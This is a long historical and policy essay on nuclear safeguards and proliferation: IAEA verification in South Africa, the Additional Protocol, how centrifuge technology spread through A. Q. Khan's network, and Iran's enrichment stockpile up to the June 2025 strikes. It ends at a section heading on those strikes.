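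The plant was designed to make weapon-grade uranium, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) describes operating problems that left it with less than expected and with a good deal of HEU below 90%. Production stopped between August 1979 and July 1981. Someone who assumed the plant had run as designed might have concluded that South Africa was hiding material. The scientists and operators who had dealt with these problems explained them to the inspectors, and Hooper says in PNNL's interviews that without such help the IAEA "would've had no chance".

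Even this cooperation had limits at first. The IAEA noted in its 1992 report that South Africa would not identify the foreign suppliers of some of its uranium. Inspectors also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they heard that the air force used a metal building for storage. They reported finding no evidence that anyone had used the site for nuclear tests or that the declared list of facilities and material was incomplete. Six months later, in March 1993, de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. The country had also drilled shafts at Vastrap for a possible test, and inspectors later watched engineers fill them with sand and barrels of concrete.

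A check on fissile material can succeed while revealing little about what a government intended to do with it. The inspectors' 1992 conclusion about South Africa's material was apparently right, since the HEU from the weapons was already in the declared stock. Demetrius Perricos, a leader of the inspections, said that if South Africa had not raised the weapons programme, the IAEA itself would have had to, because the country had far more HEU than its research reactor could explain. But when the IAEA visited a prepared test site in 1992, it reported nothing to suggest what the site was for.

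After the disclosure, South Africa promised in writing to give inspectors access to any place at any time. Its weapons engineers had kept numbered parts from each bomb, and inspectors spent about four days in a vault comparing them with the records. The inspectors then took the weapons records into the desert and burned them so that nobody could use them to build more bombs.

This openness had political causes. *I At Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of South Africa's nuclear diplomacy, accepts the usual view that the end of apartheid was the immediate reason for disarmament. The Nautilus Institute's *Verification of DPRK Nuclear Disarmament* describes South Africa as the only state to have made nuclear weapons and then disarmed completely. The South African case is good evidence that inspectors can reconstruct past production when a government is willing and has kept its records, but weak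 evidence that they could do so against a government's wishes.

### New ways to look for undeclared work

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to turn these lessons into routine practice. The name referred to a plan to finish within two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. Hooper, who ran the programme, considers environmental sampling the most important technical measure in the history of safeguards.

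Inspectors had used the same method at Yongbyon, wiping surfaces with cloth to collect particles. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle, so one particle from an enrichment plant can show how far its uranium has been enriched. If a state has declared nothing above 5% and the cloth carries a particle at 40%, the state has to explain the difference. Particles are hard to remove completely, and in Iraq they helped inspectors link equipment that soldiers had blown up and buried in the desert to the buildings it came from.

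But someone has to get close enough to take the sample. A particle may also have arrived on a visitor's clothing or on second-hand equipment, and inspectors cannot tell from it how much material a plant handled. The IAEA had problems with contaminated samples early on and needed a clean laboratory to prevent contamination.

Success in Iraq did not persuade governments to accept sampling in their own countries. The IAEA's board regarded the work there as disarmament imposed on a defeated state, not as safeguards. The IAEA therefore ran trials in about a dozen countries and offered board members the full results. Only the Iranian and Israeli members came to read them. In 1995 the IAEA began sampling wherever inspectors already had access, arguing that existing agreements allowed it.

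Satellite images help inspectors decide where to look. In the early 1990s the IAEA depended on governments for them. From the end of that decade, it could buy commercial images sharp enough to show objects about a metre across. It acquired more than 2,800 images and collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Images can reveal new buildings, buried waste and heavy power lines, but they rarely show what happens under a roof and reveal little about a centrifuge plant.

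A tip from a government's intelligence service may be the only way to learn of a hidden plant. Until the 1990s, the IAEA's board objected to using information that not every state could supply. The board made an exception for Iraq, and after it accepted the American images of North Korea in 1993, the IAEA could use such information routinely. Hooper thinks this change mattered more than the board's support for the special inspection.

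Governments may supply bad information, by mistake or on purpose. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA received documents that described an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. Baute says they were obviously false once he had a couple of hours to study them, although they had already passed through several national agencies. He blames analysts who told their superiors what they expected to hear. The IAEA could catch the error because it knew Iraq well. Similar documents about a country where it had spent less time might have been much harder to reject.

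### The Additional Protocol

Some governments told Blix that the IAEA needed no new powers, since it could already request special inspections. Hooper answered that physical access had never been the main legal problem. The IAEA lacked information, and it could hardly ask to visit a building it had no reason to suspect.

The result was the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the purpose of every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can compare these declarations with satellite images, trade data and one another. They can also visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. Under these rules, Iraq could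 not have kept most of Tuwaitha closed to inspectors.

The Protocol does not give inspectors the powers they had in Iraq after the war, and Baute worries when newspapers describe it as access "anytime, anywhere". The IAEA can ask to take samples at an undeclared location, but a state that cannot give access may offer an alternative. Each government also chooses whether to accept the Protocol. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the most basic limit on finding secret programmes is how much sovereignty states will give up.

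The IAEA also changed how it uses what it learns. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* describes a move from judging one facility at a time to evaluating a whole country, a method the IAEA introduced in 2004. Analysts now ask whether a state's declarations, imports, research and buildings make sense together. According to the paper, the older procedures were mostly quantitative, while the newer ones give qualitative results. An inspector at Rokkasho can calculate the chance that the accounts would reveal a loss of a given size, but no one can calculate the chance of finding a plant whose existence is unknown.

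### Two grades of conclusion

The number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force reached 140 in 2026, after Guinea and Somalia joined. The figure comes from *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, a June statement to the IAEA's board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna. In mid-2025, the IAEA counted another six states that had Protocols alongside narrower agreements.

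Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion for each group of states. The higher grade, called the broader conclusion, is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". To reach it, the IAEA must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. The lower grade covers only declared material. In effect, the lower grade is about whether a declaration is correct, and the higher grade is also about whether it is complete. Nuclear Engineering International reported the results for the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024:

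| Position of the state | IAEA conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation complete | all material in peaceful use | 75 |
| Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | declared material in peaceful use | 61 |
| No Protocol in force | declared material in peaceful use | 31 |
| Outdated agreement for states with little nuclear material | none | 15 |

The number of states with the broader conclusion was again 75 for 2025, according to the European Union, with evaluations continuing for 63 others. It was 69 for 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*. A state can lose the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. The IAEA has been unable to draw it for Ukraine because the war with Russia prevents inspectors from verifying some of the material there.

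Even the broader conclusion is a judgement, based on inspectors having looked widely and found nothing wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a violation might be shown unambiguously, but "compliance can never be established definitively". Inspectors detect violations most reliably when they can enter a suspected building, as they could at Yongbyon in 1992, and much less reliably when they do not know where to go.

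Some governments with nuclear plans or a disputed nuclear past still have not accepted the Protocol. In September 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6(c)* urged Syria to accept it and to help settle open questions about its earlier nuclear work. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a proposed agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Such access would not have helped inspectors find Tarmiya, because Iraq had not declared it.

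## The gas centrifuge and the Khan network: when enrichment became easier to copy

Heavy electricity use was a clue to Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya and helped inspectors check South Africa's production records. A gas centrifuge plant gives inspectors much less evidence and is harder to detect from outside. Weapons still needed fissile material, but the centrifuge made enrichment cheaper and easier to copy. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took European centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Analysts still disagree about whether controls on technology can do much to stop a determined government.

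### Diffusion and centrifuges compared

The largest wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge used gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules get through slightly more easily. Each step separated very little, so the plant had to repeat it a great many times. A centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder, pressing the heavier molecules towards the wall. It separates much more at each step than diffusion does and uses far less power.

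R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the two in a passage of *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Milan quotes the passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

| | Wartime diffusion plant | Centrifuge plant for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 12,000 at its peak | a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
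| Floor space | 44 acres under one roof | a high-school cafeteria |
| Electricity | nearly three times Detroit's consumption | one diesel generator |

The Americans were building for a much larger output, so the comparison is inexact. Kemp thought the small plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014, far below Acton's estimate of at least a few hundred million for developing enrichment. Kemp's figure seems to be the price for a team that already has the expertise, while a government starting from nothing also has to pay for its mistakes.

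Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, use a fairer measure, power per square metre of floor. A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre and a typical centrifuge plant about 160, roughly the same as a building that serves food. They concluded that infrared cameras could not pick out a centrifuge plant. Such a plant also leaks very little gas. Instruments cannot detect the leaks from more than a few kilometres away, so they are of little use unless someone already suspects the site.

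Diffusion plants were much easier to find than centrifuge plants. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, recounts how the CIA discovered a diffusion plant by studying a magazine photograph of a Soviet electrical station. Over several months, its analysts worked out where the power was going and found that they could not account for much of it, which led them to the plant.

The centrifuge also made peaceful and military enrichment harder to separate. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make HEU for dozens of weapons a year, and that its owner could start doing so within days. Buying enriched fuel abroad is often cheaper than owning a plant, but even if domestic enrichment cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more. A government can therefore plausibly say that it wants a plant in case foreign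 suppliers cut it off.

### How centrifuge technology spread

In 1940 American scientists considered diffusion and the centrifuge the two methods most likely to work on a large scale, according to OSTI's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, part of an official history. The centrifuge was favoured at first, and its 1941 budget was nearly four times that of diffusion, but the managers concentrated the work in one laboratory, under Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia. Beams could not make the machines reliable, and the project dropped them in 1944.

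The solution came from the Soviet Union, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked on centrifuges with other captured specialists. Wellerstein, drawing on an earlier history by Kemp, writes that they got a few engineering details right, without any great secret or special materials. The ideas they used were all older than the Manhattan Project. The Americans' design had failed, and they had wrongly blamed the method itself.

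The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and he spent part of the next few years in Virginia showing the Americans how his centrifuge worked. The progress reports seem to have been unclassified. By 1960 American officials had realised that small, hidden enrichment plants were becoming possible, and they began to classify the technology together with the Dutch, West German and British governments. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee warned in Time's *Atoms at Retail* that weapon-grade material was now "within the reach of not just a few but of many nations". American arms control specialists recognised that secrecy could not stop the technology from spreading, because the most important advances had come from outside the United States and European scientists could keep working on them with fewer restrictions.

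European governments had a commercial reason to develop the gas centrifuge, because they did not want to depend on the United States for reactor fuel. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop it together, and the resulting company, Urenco, was founded the next year.

### Khan's route from the Netherlands to Pakistan

Pakistan decided in about 1972 to develop nuclear weapons, and India's test in 1974 made the effort more urgent. Khan was then working for an engineering firm that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner, and in 1974 he gained access to classified centrifuge designs. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that Khan saw so much because the Dutch were in a hurry to set up a German machine.

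Khan left for Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan needed equipment as well as designs, so it sent buyers to its embassies, and Khan used the contacts he had made in Europe. The United States pressed France over the reprocessing plant France had promised Pakistan, which may have encouraged Pakistan to concentrate on enrichment. The centrifuges eventually produced enough HEU for several weapons, and Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

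Khan stole the designs, so he did not need an export licence for them. The Dutch government investigated the theft and tightened security, but other governments were slow to learn from the case. In the early 1990s, Germany confirmed that experts from a German firm had passed centrifuge know-how to Iraq. Urenco went through a full security review only after that. The review found no evidence against Urenco's own staff, but it led the company to restrict what consultants and contractors could see.

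### What Khan sold

Khan's suppliers later sold to other governments. Iran received its first blueprints and parts in about 1987. Khan also made Iraq an offer, which Iraq refused because it feared a trap. According to the confession that press reports attributed to Khan, North Korea received designs, a few assembled machines and a shopping list for thousands more.

Bush (2004), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, described how Khan's network worked. Khan was its chief scientist and salesman. His deputy, B. S. A. Tahir, handled the money and arranged the shipping, using a computer company he ran in Dubai as a front. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts from Pakistani designs and sent them to Dubai, where Tahir forwarded them to customers. Other agents set up companies to trick legitimate manufacturers into selling them controlled goods.

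Libya, the most ambitious customer, ordered 5,000 advanced centrifuges with supporting equipment in 2000 and later raised the order to 10,000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces Libya's equipment and materials to entities in thirteen countries: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Libya also obtained a precision workshop to support its own programme, and documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA was disturbed to find that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to copy and pass on.

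### How the network came to light

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya. They let the business continue while they learned who was involved. In 2003 they followed a shipment of parts from the Malaysian factory to Dubai and onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship on its way to Libya and found containers of centrifuge parts listed as used machine parts.

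Libya was already talking to Britain and the United States about giving up its weapons programmes when the two governments confronted it with the evidence. On 19 December 2003 it announced that it would give them up. On 4 February 2004 Khan admitted on Pakistani television that he had secretly helped Libya, Iran and North Korea, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards, as the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* reports.

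Bush presented the case as a victory for intelligence. The Taipei Times (2004) pointed out that the victory came after all three customers had received the technology. Waiting let the agencies map the network, but it also gave the buyers more time to learn.

Even Libya's confession was incomplete at first. After members of the network gave the IAEA information that did not fit Libya's account, Libya revised its timeline. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* notes that Libya's contacts with Khan had begun about a decade earlier than it had said. The IAEA eventually found Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its own findings, a phrase it uses when it has no credible evidence against a statement but too little information to confirm it.

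### What export rules missed and what they caught

Khan's agents lied to exporters about the buyer, spread orders across many firms and had parts made where officials were less likely to recognise them. Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group was no guarantee against this. Eight of the thirteen countries on the IAEA's list belong to it today.

Iraq had exposed the same weakness earlier. David Albright, who worked with the IAEA there, told a Wilson Center audience that the German company H+H Metalform had been a key supplier to Iraq's centrifuge programme, and that this was discovered only because of the 1991 Gulf War.

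Export controls still made the business slower and riskier. Montgomery notes that Khan's customers used the same kinds of parts, so once intelligence agencies knew what to look for, each order could reveal another programme. In his account, North Korea's order for aluminium tubes was a good clue that the agencies handled badly. Such clues can also mislead. Iraq ordered aluminium tubes for rocket motors, and before the 2003 war American officials cited the order as evidence of a revived centrifuge programme.

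In response, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, which requires every state to control exports and make private proliferation a crime. Wood and colleagues call these requirements hard to carry out, particularly for poor countries. The United States and ten other countries had already launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003, under which members cooperate to search suspect ships and aircraft. Bush also wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country without a full-scale working plant. In 2011 the group's members settled for conditions on such sales.

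### Kemp's argument against relying on technology controls

Kemp thinks such repairs cannot restore the old barrier. He examined how centrifuges were developed in about twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He also drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that technology had been a real obstacle, but that this obstacle gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

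Kemp starts from the fact that a first bomb does not need an efficient centrifuge. Urenco has to enrich uranium cheaply enough to compete, but a government that wants one bomb a year can use inefficient machines. The basic design has not changed since the 1960s, while education and manufacturing have improved almost everywhere. Kemp argues that nearly all states could now build it without foreign help and without materials that exporters can control.

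Historical evidence indicates that most of the countries Kemp studied did not need Khan. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that fourteen acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts thirteen of twenty that acquired them without outside help and adds that several others could have. Kemp concludes that present export rules would not have stopped these programmes, because there was little for the rules to block.

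Kemp also argues that a centrifuge plant built without foreign help is hard to detect, because the country leaves no trail of import orders and a small plant emits little that outsiders can observe. Governments can't rely on suppliers or inspectors to catch a state that can build a plant alone and hide it, so Kemp wants them to address the reasons states seek weapons. They should try to reduce the security threats that lead some states to want a bomb, and make leaders who want one for status expect disgrace instead, as he thinks has happened with chemical weapons.

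Kemp would keep export controls. By Nextgov's account, he accepts that they hold back better centrifuges and other routes to a weapon. They also force a country to spend time solving problems a supplier could have solved. He objects to treating that delay as a lasting barrier.

### Libya and the problem of running a programme

Libya is the obvious counterexample. It had money, outside help and about twenty years, and never enriched any uranium.

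Libya's centrifuge program began in the early 1980s with a foreign expert, who left in 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. The IAEA reports that when Khan offered to sell the technology in January 1984, a Libyan official judged that it required more scientific and industrial capacity than Libya had. Libya later bought some of Khan's information and decided that it had paid too much. It tried again in 1995, received 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more in 1997, and had successfully run a single centrifuge by October 2000. It had begun to link machines into working groups but had finished none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Parts for its large order began arriving in quantity that December, but they included no rotating parts. Inspectors found the equipment still in its boxes when they examined it in January 2004.

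Kemp told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, had been limited by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. A state still has to know how to run a research programme, and he concedes that technical barriers make this weakness worse. His explanation is plausible, but it narrows his claim. If nearly every state has the technical means but some cannot organise themselves to use them, then the centrifuge is "within reach" of those states only in a technical sense. Export controls can still matter a great deal for them, because badly run programmes are the most likely to need foreign help.

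The historical record also leaves doubt about how far the claim extends. Italy and Sweden, two of the countries that Kemp says developed centrifuges independently, are advanced industrial economies, so their success is weaker evidence about a poor country with few engineers. A country with a working centrifuge also still has more work to do, as Libya found in 2000. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* states that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and bought illicitly from abroad.

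Khan's customers may have bought from him because they were unable to build centrifuges themselves, or because buying looked quicker. Montgomery thinks buying often made things worse. Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans also did not include the tacit knowledge of the people who drew them up, so his customers could not tell why a part had to be made in a particular way. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge of its own but dropped it for Khan's. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete Khan's design, compared with an average of two years for simple home-grown centrifuges.

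Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation, because it slowed the buyers and exposed them. This seems too generous, because Montgomery assumes that the buyers would otherwise have built simple machines, which Libya had already failed to do. Pakistan did obtain its bomb, and Iran went on to build an enrichment industry.

North Korea is the hardest case for Montgomery's argument. It chose a better Pakistani centrifuge design than Iran and Libya had, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery replies that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not make that test happen sooner. But the centrifuges gave North Korea a second source of fissile material and, as he accepts, enlarged its stockpile.

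Evidence from North Korea also qualifies the claim that centrifuge plants are invisible. According to Montgomery, heat from a building at Kangson helped analysts find what is probably a secret enrichment plant. This is hard to reconcile with Wood and colleagues' view that such plants are too cool for infrared cameras to find. A large plant in a country under constant observation may be detectable even if a small one elsewhere is not.

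### Why only nine states have the bomb

Early forecasters expected many more nuclear powers, largely because they assumed that any country able to build the bomb would. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation. Carl Robichaud, who manages grants on nuclear risk, recounts these forecasts in the magazine Asterisk. In early 1963 US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara named eight countries that might have nuclear weapons within ten years: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden.

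Four of the eight eventually built them. The other four, Australia, West Germany, Japan and Sweden, were rich and technically advanced, so a lack of technology does not easily explain their restraint. Montgomery says they never got beyond exploring the idea because they lacked a clear reason to continue.

Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. The United States protected allies that did without it, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in its own bloc. Export controls made a weapon slower and more expensive to build, and governments that tried anyway risked sanctions or military attack. He thinks the spread of a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these.

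Most countries experienced several of these factors at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Australia, West Germany and Japan had American protection, which could explain their choice without any norm. Sweden belonged to no alliance, so it is better evidence that a capable country can decide for other reasons that a bomb is not worth having. The NPT may also have reassured neighbours. Jenkins thinks its members value it because none wants to start an arms race with the countries next door.

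Kemp's case for working on motives is strongest for countries like these. It is weaker for governments with powerful enemies and few friends, and Kemp calls North Korea and Iran difficult cases. The United States cannot easily offer protection to a government that sees it as the main threat, and a leader who is already an outcast has little reputation to lose. For such countries, limiting supply may be the main option left.

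The two approaches also affect each other. The Libyan official chose to turn Khan down in 1984 because the technology was difficult. Export controls can raise the price of a bomb enough to change a government's mind, or delay its programme until its interests change. Libya's programme was still unfinished in 2003, when its leaders had come to value better relations with the West. Nobody can show that controls caused the whole delay, but Libya would have had much more to bargain with if it had already had a working plant.

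### Lasers, 3D printing and artificial intelligence

Laser enrichment, which uses light tuned to affect one uranium isotope more than the other, might weaken the barrier again. The United States Enrichment Corporation gave up the American laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2003 it also dropped Silex, a process from an Australian company, as too expensive. General Electric bought the rights to Silex in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi applied in 2009 for a licence to build a commercial plant.

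GE Hitachi said that a Silex laser enrichment plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. Acton, writing in 2016, asked whether a secret one would therefore be harder to find, and whether the company could keep the process secret for decades. He also worried that commercial success would encourage other countries to develop their own lasers. The history of the centrifuge supports that worry, since American managers dismissed it until Zippe's team made it work. But laser enrichment's long and expensive record of failure suggests that it is a poor choice for a government in a hurry, especially one that could build a simple centrifuge.

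3D printing could make centrifuges easier to build, and the digital files it uses are easier to smuggle than crates of parts. Montgomery doubts that this will matter much soon. Large components are hard to print, printed parts still need skilled finishing, and engineers know less about how they behave under stress. Some of the necessary metal powders are already under export control, so an order for them could be a warning, like an order for tubes. Most printers were uncontrolled when he wrote, and he recommends licensing the most capable ones.

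Montgomery expects artificial intelligence to help both those building secret enrichment plants and those looking for them. It could speed up the design of centrifuge parts, but also search satellite images and trade records for signs of a hidden plant. In one trial, software that searched news articles for signs of proliferation missed cases that experts already knew about. That trial was in 2021, so it is a poor guide to what current systems can do. Montgomery's confidence that new technology will change little depends heavily on the need for tacit knowledge that Khan's customers could not buy with the blueprints. If AI systems become good at diagnosing why a machine keeps failing, they could supply some of that knowledge.

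## Iran from 2003 to 2026: a measured stockpile that inspectors lost sight of

Iran secretly began building an enrichment industry using centrifuge designs bought from Khan's suppliers. IAEA inspectors uncovered undeclared work in 2003, monitored the programme closely under a 2015 agreement, and were still measuring Iran's most highly enriched uranium in June 2025. Israel and the United States then bombed the plants, and inspectors have not seen the uranium since. As of December 2026, the IAEA does not know how much of it Iran has or where it is.

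### Undeclared sites and stray particles

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA officials who visited in February 2003 found a pilot enrichment plant and, under construction, underground halls for tens of thousands of centrifuges. Iran replied that it had not yet been required to declare either. Under the rule it followed at the time, a state had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iran then accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, under which a state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build it.

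Iran had no such defence for its other secret work. In 1991 it imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China without declaring it. Inspectors checked this material in 2003 and found that 1.9 kg of uranium gas was missing. Iran said the cylinders had leaked. That October it admitted that its engineers had used the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran.

The IAEA also took swipe samples at Natanz and Kalaye, and laboratories found particles of HEU, which raised the suspicion that Iran had made it. Iran denied this and said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment, which meant admitting that it had not developed the centrifuges by itself, as it had earlier claimed. In 2005 Pakistan let the IAEA examine old centrifuge parts, and the results tended to support Iran's account of most of the particles.

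In October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany went to Tehran to negotiate. Iran gave the IAEA a dossier on its nuclear work, but the dossier left out where the centrifuge parts had come from, according to a timeline by the American broadcaster KTVZ. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in November and signed an Additional Protocol in December. The IAEA and Western governments think Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran maintains that its work has always been peaceful.

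The suspension ended within three years. In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol and resumed enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second Iranian enrichment plant, Fordow, dug into a mountain near Qom. Despite the sanctions, by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was enriching some uranium to nearly 20%.

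### Breakout time

The negotiations that followed centred on breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb, which most estimates put at several months to more than a year. Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium the state already has, how highly enriched that uranium is, and how many centrifuges the state can run.

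The level of enrichment matters because most of the work of reaching weapon grade comes early. According to published estimates, a state has done between two-thirds and three-quarters of that work when its uranium reaches 5% enrichment, about nine-tenths at 20%, and 97 to 99% at 60%. The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.

Before the 2015 agreement, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. They wanted to extend it to at least a year so governments would have time to confirm a violation, debate it and act.

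### The 2015 agreement

Iran signed the agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted limits far beyond those in the NPT, which sets no ceiling on enrichment.

| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | no more than 300 kg of uranium gas, which contains 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
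| Centrifuges | about 6,100 installed, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Fordow | no enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge parts | continuous monitoring of the production of key components | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | monitoring of all production | 25 years |

The limits reinforced one another. A stock of 203 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Iran could not have made a bomb's worth of HEU from its permitted stock alone, however long it ran the centrifuges. It would also have had to enrich a great deal of natural uranium.

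Inspectors monitored the supply chain because a small centrifuge plant is hard to find. They could not search every building in Iran, but they could follow uranium from the mine and key centrifuge parts from the workshop. To run a secret plant, Iran would have needed secret sources of both uranium and centrifuges, which gave inspectors and intelligence agencies more chances to detect the effort. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again and to follow a procedure that would settle disputes over access to a suspicious site within 24 days.

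Israel's government and many American politicians objected that the limits would expire and that Iran could then legally expand its enrichment industry. Some also thought 24 days gave Iran too long to clean up a site. Supporters answered that no other policy had lengthened Iran's breakout time, and that most of the monitoring would outlast the limits on centrifuges. The agreement did not last long enough to test the objection about expiry. While all the parties were carrying out the agreement, the IAEA repeatedly found Iran within its limits on enrichment and enriched uranium.

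### From the American withdrawal to 60%

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them one after another, starting with the cap on its uranium stockpile. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. Power reactors do not need uranium enriched to that level, and the IAEA noted in June 2026 that no other NPT member without nuclear weapons had ever produced and accumulated it. But Iran's safeguards agreement did not forbid this, as long as Iran declared the uranium and let inspectors measure it.

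Iran was also reducing what inspectors could see. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, dates the serious restrictions to 2021, the year Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. That February, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. Cameras kept recording there for a while, but Iran had them removed in June 2022. The IAEA could still measure uranium at the declared plants, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

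Where inspectors still had access, their figures were precise. The IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 274.8 kg in early February 2025 and 408.6 kg in mid-May. The increase contained about 80 kg of uranium-235, so Iran was adding roughly one significant quantity a month. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had been warning governments for years. UN News' *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024) reports that he told the board the stock was still growing and Iran had not reversed its decision to bar several inspectors.

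In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 days, which is shorter than the IAEA's one-month detection goal for HEU. In principle, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb before a routine check. But inspectors were visiting its enrichment plants more than once a month, so Iran would have been taking a large risk. Even immediate detection would have given other governments less than two weeks to stop the enrichment.

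In a separate dispute about past activity, inspectors had been asking since 2019 about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, and had received no credible explanation. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran told the IAEA the same day that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day.

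### The stock on 13 June 2025

The IAEA has estimated the uranium stockpile Iran held when the attacks began. The last column gives the most uranium-235 each part could contain, because material listed as "up to 5%" may be enriched to less than 5%.

| Enrichment level | Uranium in gas form (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
| up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
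| up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 |

Another 834.4 kg was in other chemical forms, bringing the total to 9,874.9 kg, almost 50 times what the 2015 agreement had allowed.

The uranium at 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60). That is 10.6 times the 25 kg in a significant quantity, which is why Iran is commonly said to have had enough for ten bombs if it enriched the material further. The 5% stock may have held slightly more uranium-235, but enriching it to weapon grade would take far more work.

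The figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate of how much Iran had on 13 June 2025, though news reports often give it as the current amount. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and calculated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. Those 8 kg contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the estimate for that date was very good. The IAEA has given no figure for any later date.

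### The strikes and the loss of continuity

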